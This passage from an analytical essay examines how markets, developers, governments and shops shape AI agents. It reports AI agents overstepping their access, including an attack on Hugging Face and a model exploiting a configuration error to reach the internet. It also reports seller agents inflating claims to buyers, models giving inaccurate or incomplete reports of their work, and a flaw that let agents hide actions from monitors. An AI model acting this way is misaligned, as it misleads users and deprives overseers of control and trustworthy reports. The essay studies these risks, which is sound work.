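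This still falls short of resource seeking, because winning customers was the sellers' assigned task. The market also did not replace any seller with a copy of a more successful one, so it was not selection in Lewontin's sense. The sellers changed their own descriptions, and how far they went depended on the model. The incentive and instructions were the same for all five, so the difference probably came from how their developers had trained them. In shorter reruns, adding a sentence to the instructions that asked sellers to claim only what their tool returned made the Gemini sellers' inflation mild. Telling them that revenue depended entirely on being selected made it worse.

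Tang and colleagues left names, prices and records of past use out of the tool descriptions, which removed most of what protects buyers in a real shop. They suggest that a platform could publish what each tool returns when it runs, so that buyers could check the descriptions.

Reputation can also lead to an unequal distribution of work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance market in which agents bid for jobs, trained to improve their skills and built up public ratings. When agents could take many jobs at once, those with the best ratings took a disproportionate share. With a single type of job, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one agent has everything), was 0.70. With 64 types, agents could specialise, and it fell to 0.24.

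So an agent with more capacity can spread further in a market that rewards reputation. But the experimenters set the capacity, and the agents in these runs acted at random, so this result doesn't depend on any agent trying to gain more capacity. In a separate comparison, Chiu and colleagues prompted agents to assess their own skills, watch their rivals and plan ahead. Those agents won 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts. This is evidence that markets reward planning, and people can want an agent to plan without wanting it to collect passwords.

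Outside simulations, the July agents acquired a great deal of access, and OpenAI responded by locking away the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The access helped other agents while the attack lasted, but it did not lead to wider use of the model.

### By-product or defect

The same cases support two readings. In the first, overreach is a by-product of what the market rewards. Buyers want agents that don't give up, developers train for that, and some of the resulting agents don't stop where they should. In the second, overreach is a defect that loses sales, so developers will train it out. The cancelled release fits both readings, since the training that made the model less likely to give up may also have made it overstep, and OpenAI judged the result unfit to sell.

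The right reading for a given product depends on what buyers gain from persistence, how much overreach harms them and how much of that harm they notice. A buyer who misses some of her losses, like the owner of the bookkeeping agent, will tolerate more overreach than is good for her, and she has little reason to count harm to others. Hugging Face, for example, was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the attack, and the misled buyers in Tang and colleagues' market were not the sellers' clients.

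This makes an agent's reports on its own work especially important. A programmer can see an unwanted change in her code, but she may have to rely on the agent's report to know which files it read or which accounts it used. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports would have caused customers to notice a smaller share of its overreach, which would have weakened the pressure on OpenAI to fix it. GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to omit obstacles from its reports could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

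Under the by-product reading, overreach can become common even if the access an agent acquires never helps it spread, because selection for persistence would spread overreach too, as selection for brevity spread wrong answers in the arithmetic market. A market would select for resource seeking itself only if it favoured agents because of what they had acquired. That might happen if an agent with access to more of a company's accounts did better work, and the company then gave it more accounts to manage. But people would then be granting the access, so the agent would not need to seize it.

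## Whether developers, governments and site owners can hold agents back

Those who control agents' access can refuse it. During 2026, developers halted some of their own training, governments discussed limits, and Amazon turned shopping agents away. Gwern argued that the pressure to adopt agents would never go away. If that pressure is as strong as he thought, restraint should be brief, cover only part of the business, or drive customers to rivals.

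### What the developers paused

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

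A second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause covered reinforcement learning and OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

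Anthropic also paused twice. In August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay to pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as writing that no safety incident had caused it. He wanted stronger safeguards first and warned that the delay could last beyond January.

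| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
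| Anthropic, winter | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the restart date for the largest run. None of these pauses took an agent off sale. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to affecting customers, but in October OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for automating work such as invoice processing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

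OpenAI also used agents to make its agents safer. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon. Its new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity as it produces each token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

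Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it watches. If a customer's agent had the same overhead, a $1 task would cost $1.20. A 40 per cent saving from Anthropic's latest price cut would bring that down to 72 cents. Competitive pressure is therefore much less likely to drive out monitoring than it is to drive out long pauses. But monitoring can fail. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

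### What the pauses cost

OpenAI told reporters little about the effects of its pauses beyond "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its sales didn't suffer at first. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for about 25 of the third quarter's 92 days, yet its revenue rose nearly 50 per cent from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue grew at about the same rate.

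Those figures couldn't have shown much damage, because customers were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. A training pause reduces revenue later, when a new model arrives late or not at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue did not grow in October or November, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's projections.

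The timing fits the cancelled October release, but the company had also cut prices, which lowers revenue unless customers buy more. Comparing the $50 billion with earlier reports of about $70 billion would exaggerate the damage, because *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes part of the difference to accounting.

Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic either. It had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to the longer Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. On the same day a broker began recommending the shares and the company joined an MSCI stock index, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argued that slowing down may even suit AI companies, because each new model costs more than the last and investors can see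 a path to profit more easily if the spending stops climbing.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic weakened a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost exactly what the competition view predicts, because a company close behind or just ahead of its rivals has the strongest temptation to skip safeguards.

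Employees described the same pressure. In July, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to set a deliberate pace.

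Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to match that. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was among the supporters. But Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that there was still pressure to accelerate. President Trump was sceptical of the calls to slow down, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips used to train new models, disagreed with them.

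If rivals agree to slow down together, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring a slowdown would remove that risk and would also bind companies that don't want to slow down.

Governments had not passed such a law by December. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor might discover that a company's agents overstep, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company stop selling them. The European Union has binding rules but has postponed many of them. The rules for high-risk uses, which would cover an agent that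 screens job applicants, will now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. This argument depends heavily on how much Chinese developers gain by learning from American work. If they could make the same discoveries on their own, a delay would shrink the lead more.

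In his November essay, Amodei asked for a federal law, arguing that voluntary measures would never bind everyone. Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours, proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass people that would rise as safeguards improved. They didn't explain what role the government should have. OpenAI's researchers also wanted common rules, because otherwise careful companies would lose to reckless ones. Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Whether or not they are right, both companies were asking for limits that would also apply to their rivals.

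### Shops that turn agents away

A website can refuse agents without its rivals' agreement. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon argued that the assistant entered customers' accounts covertly and created security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

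In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon's site while the case continued. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without permission (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges held that "whoever" means a person, so the shopper who directs the software is the one accessing Amazon's computers.

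The judges also considered where the software runs. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. Perplexity's servers therefore never connect to Amazon's. The court found that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests the decision may give agent developers some protection.

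That protection may not extend to more autonomous agents. Meta's Muse runs in the cloud, so the developer's computer visits the shop, possibly while the user is asleep. A court could still decide that the user is the one gaining access, but it would need a different argument about the computers involved.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September. The court left in place its opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later Amazon blocked Meta's Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store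 customers' login details, though Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords.

Amazon now relies mainly on its terms of use, which the court left it free to enforce. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. On 1 December a judge dismissed some of the claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). After 13 months in court, Amazon still had no order in force against Perplexity's agent, whereas it had blocked Muse less than two weeks after Meta released it.

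Amazon's block did not obviously slow downloads of Muse, but what Muse's users did next would be a better measure of its effect. If they had Muse shop elsewhere, Amazon lost sales by refusing agents and will probably want to make a deal. If they went back to buying from Amazon themselves, a large enough shop can keep agents out. The block is fairly close to a natural experiment, because Muse kept working at other shops.

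Blocking can also lead the market to select for agents that hide what they are. Suppose a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself and catches half of those that don't. An honest agent then completes no orders there, while a disguised one completes half, so customers have a reason to choose the disguised one. Amazon says it wants agents to operate openly and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Shops can encourage openness only if some of them let honest agents in.

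### An AI that only answers questions

Another way to restrain agents is to sell AI that isn't an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has revived a version of Karnofsky's proposal to build AI that never acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" in two parts. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions and estimates how uncertain each answer is. If the programmer asked why the shop's sales tax was wrong, it might give a 90 per cent probability that the code applies the discount and the tax in the wrong order, and 5 per cent that the tax rate is out of date. She would then fix the code herself.

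In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop non-agentic AI, with about $30 million from donors. One of them was Jaan Tallinn, who had argued with Karnofsky in 2011 about whether an AI built as a tool would remain one. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, about 2,700 times as much. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, or roughly $30 million every six hours. Non-agentic AI had little funding at the start by comparison, but these figures don't measure demand for it, because LawZero had no product for customers to reject.

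Bengio and his colleagues also suggested that a Scientist AI could check agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm. The agent could go ahead only if the probability was low enough. Claude Code's auto mode already has a classifier in a similar role. Companies that use agents have more reason to pay for a better checker than for an adviser that leaves them to do the work. But a good checker would make people more willing to let agents act alone, so the most marketable form of non-agentic AI might well speed up the adoption of agents.

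### How much time restraint bought

So far, restrictions have changed how agents are trained and where they can operate more than they have changed the direction of the market. OpenAI now runs training without internet access and monitors it more closely, and Muse can't shop at Amazon. But the companies that paused went on selling agents, and OpenAI kept adding new ones.

The pauses probably slowed the improvement of agents a little. The 50 per cent time horizon of Anthropic's models grew from about an hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, which means it doubled every 3.3 months or so. If that pace continued, a delay of $\tau$ months would reduce the time horizon customers had on any given date to a fraction

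$$2^{-\tau/3.3}$$

of what it would have been. A six-week delay gives about 75 per cent, and 25 days gives about 84 per cent. These figures exaggerate the effect, because both companies continued smaller-scale research during their pauses. They also describe a one-time loss. Once training resumes, agents improve as fast as before, only a few weeks behind schedule.

Amodei's November proposals could slow the pace of AI progress. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors, and regulators could extend the wait. If each generation of models takes six months and depends entirely on help from the one before, adding two or three months to every generation would slow progress by a quarter to a third. The true reduction would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. The rule would directly restrict agents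 doing AI research, the use that developers would have reason to continue even if their customers lost interest.
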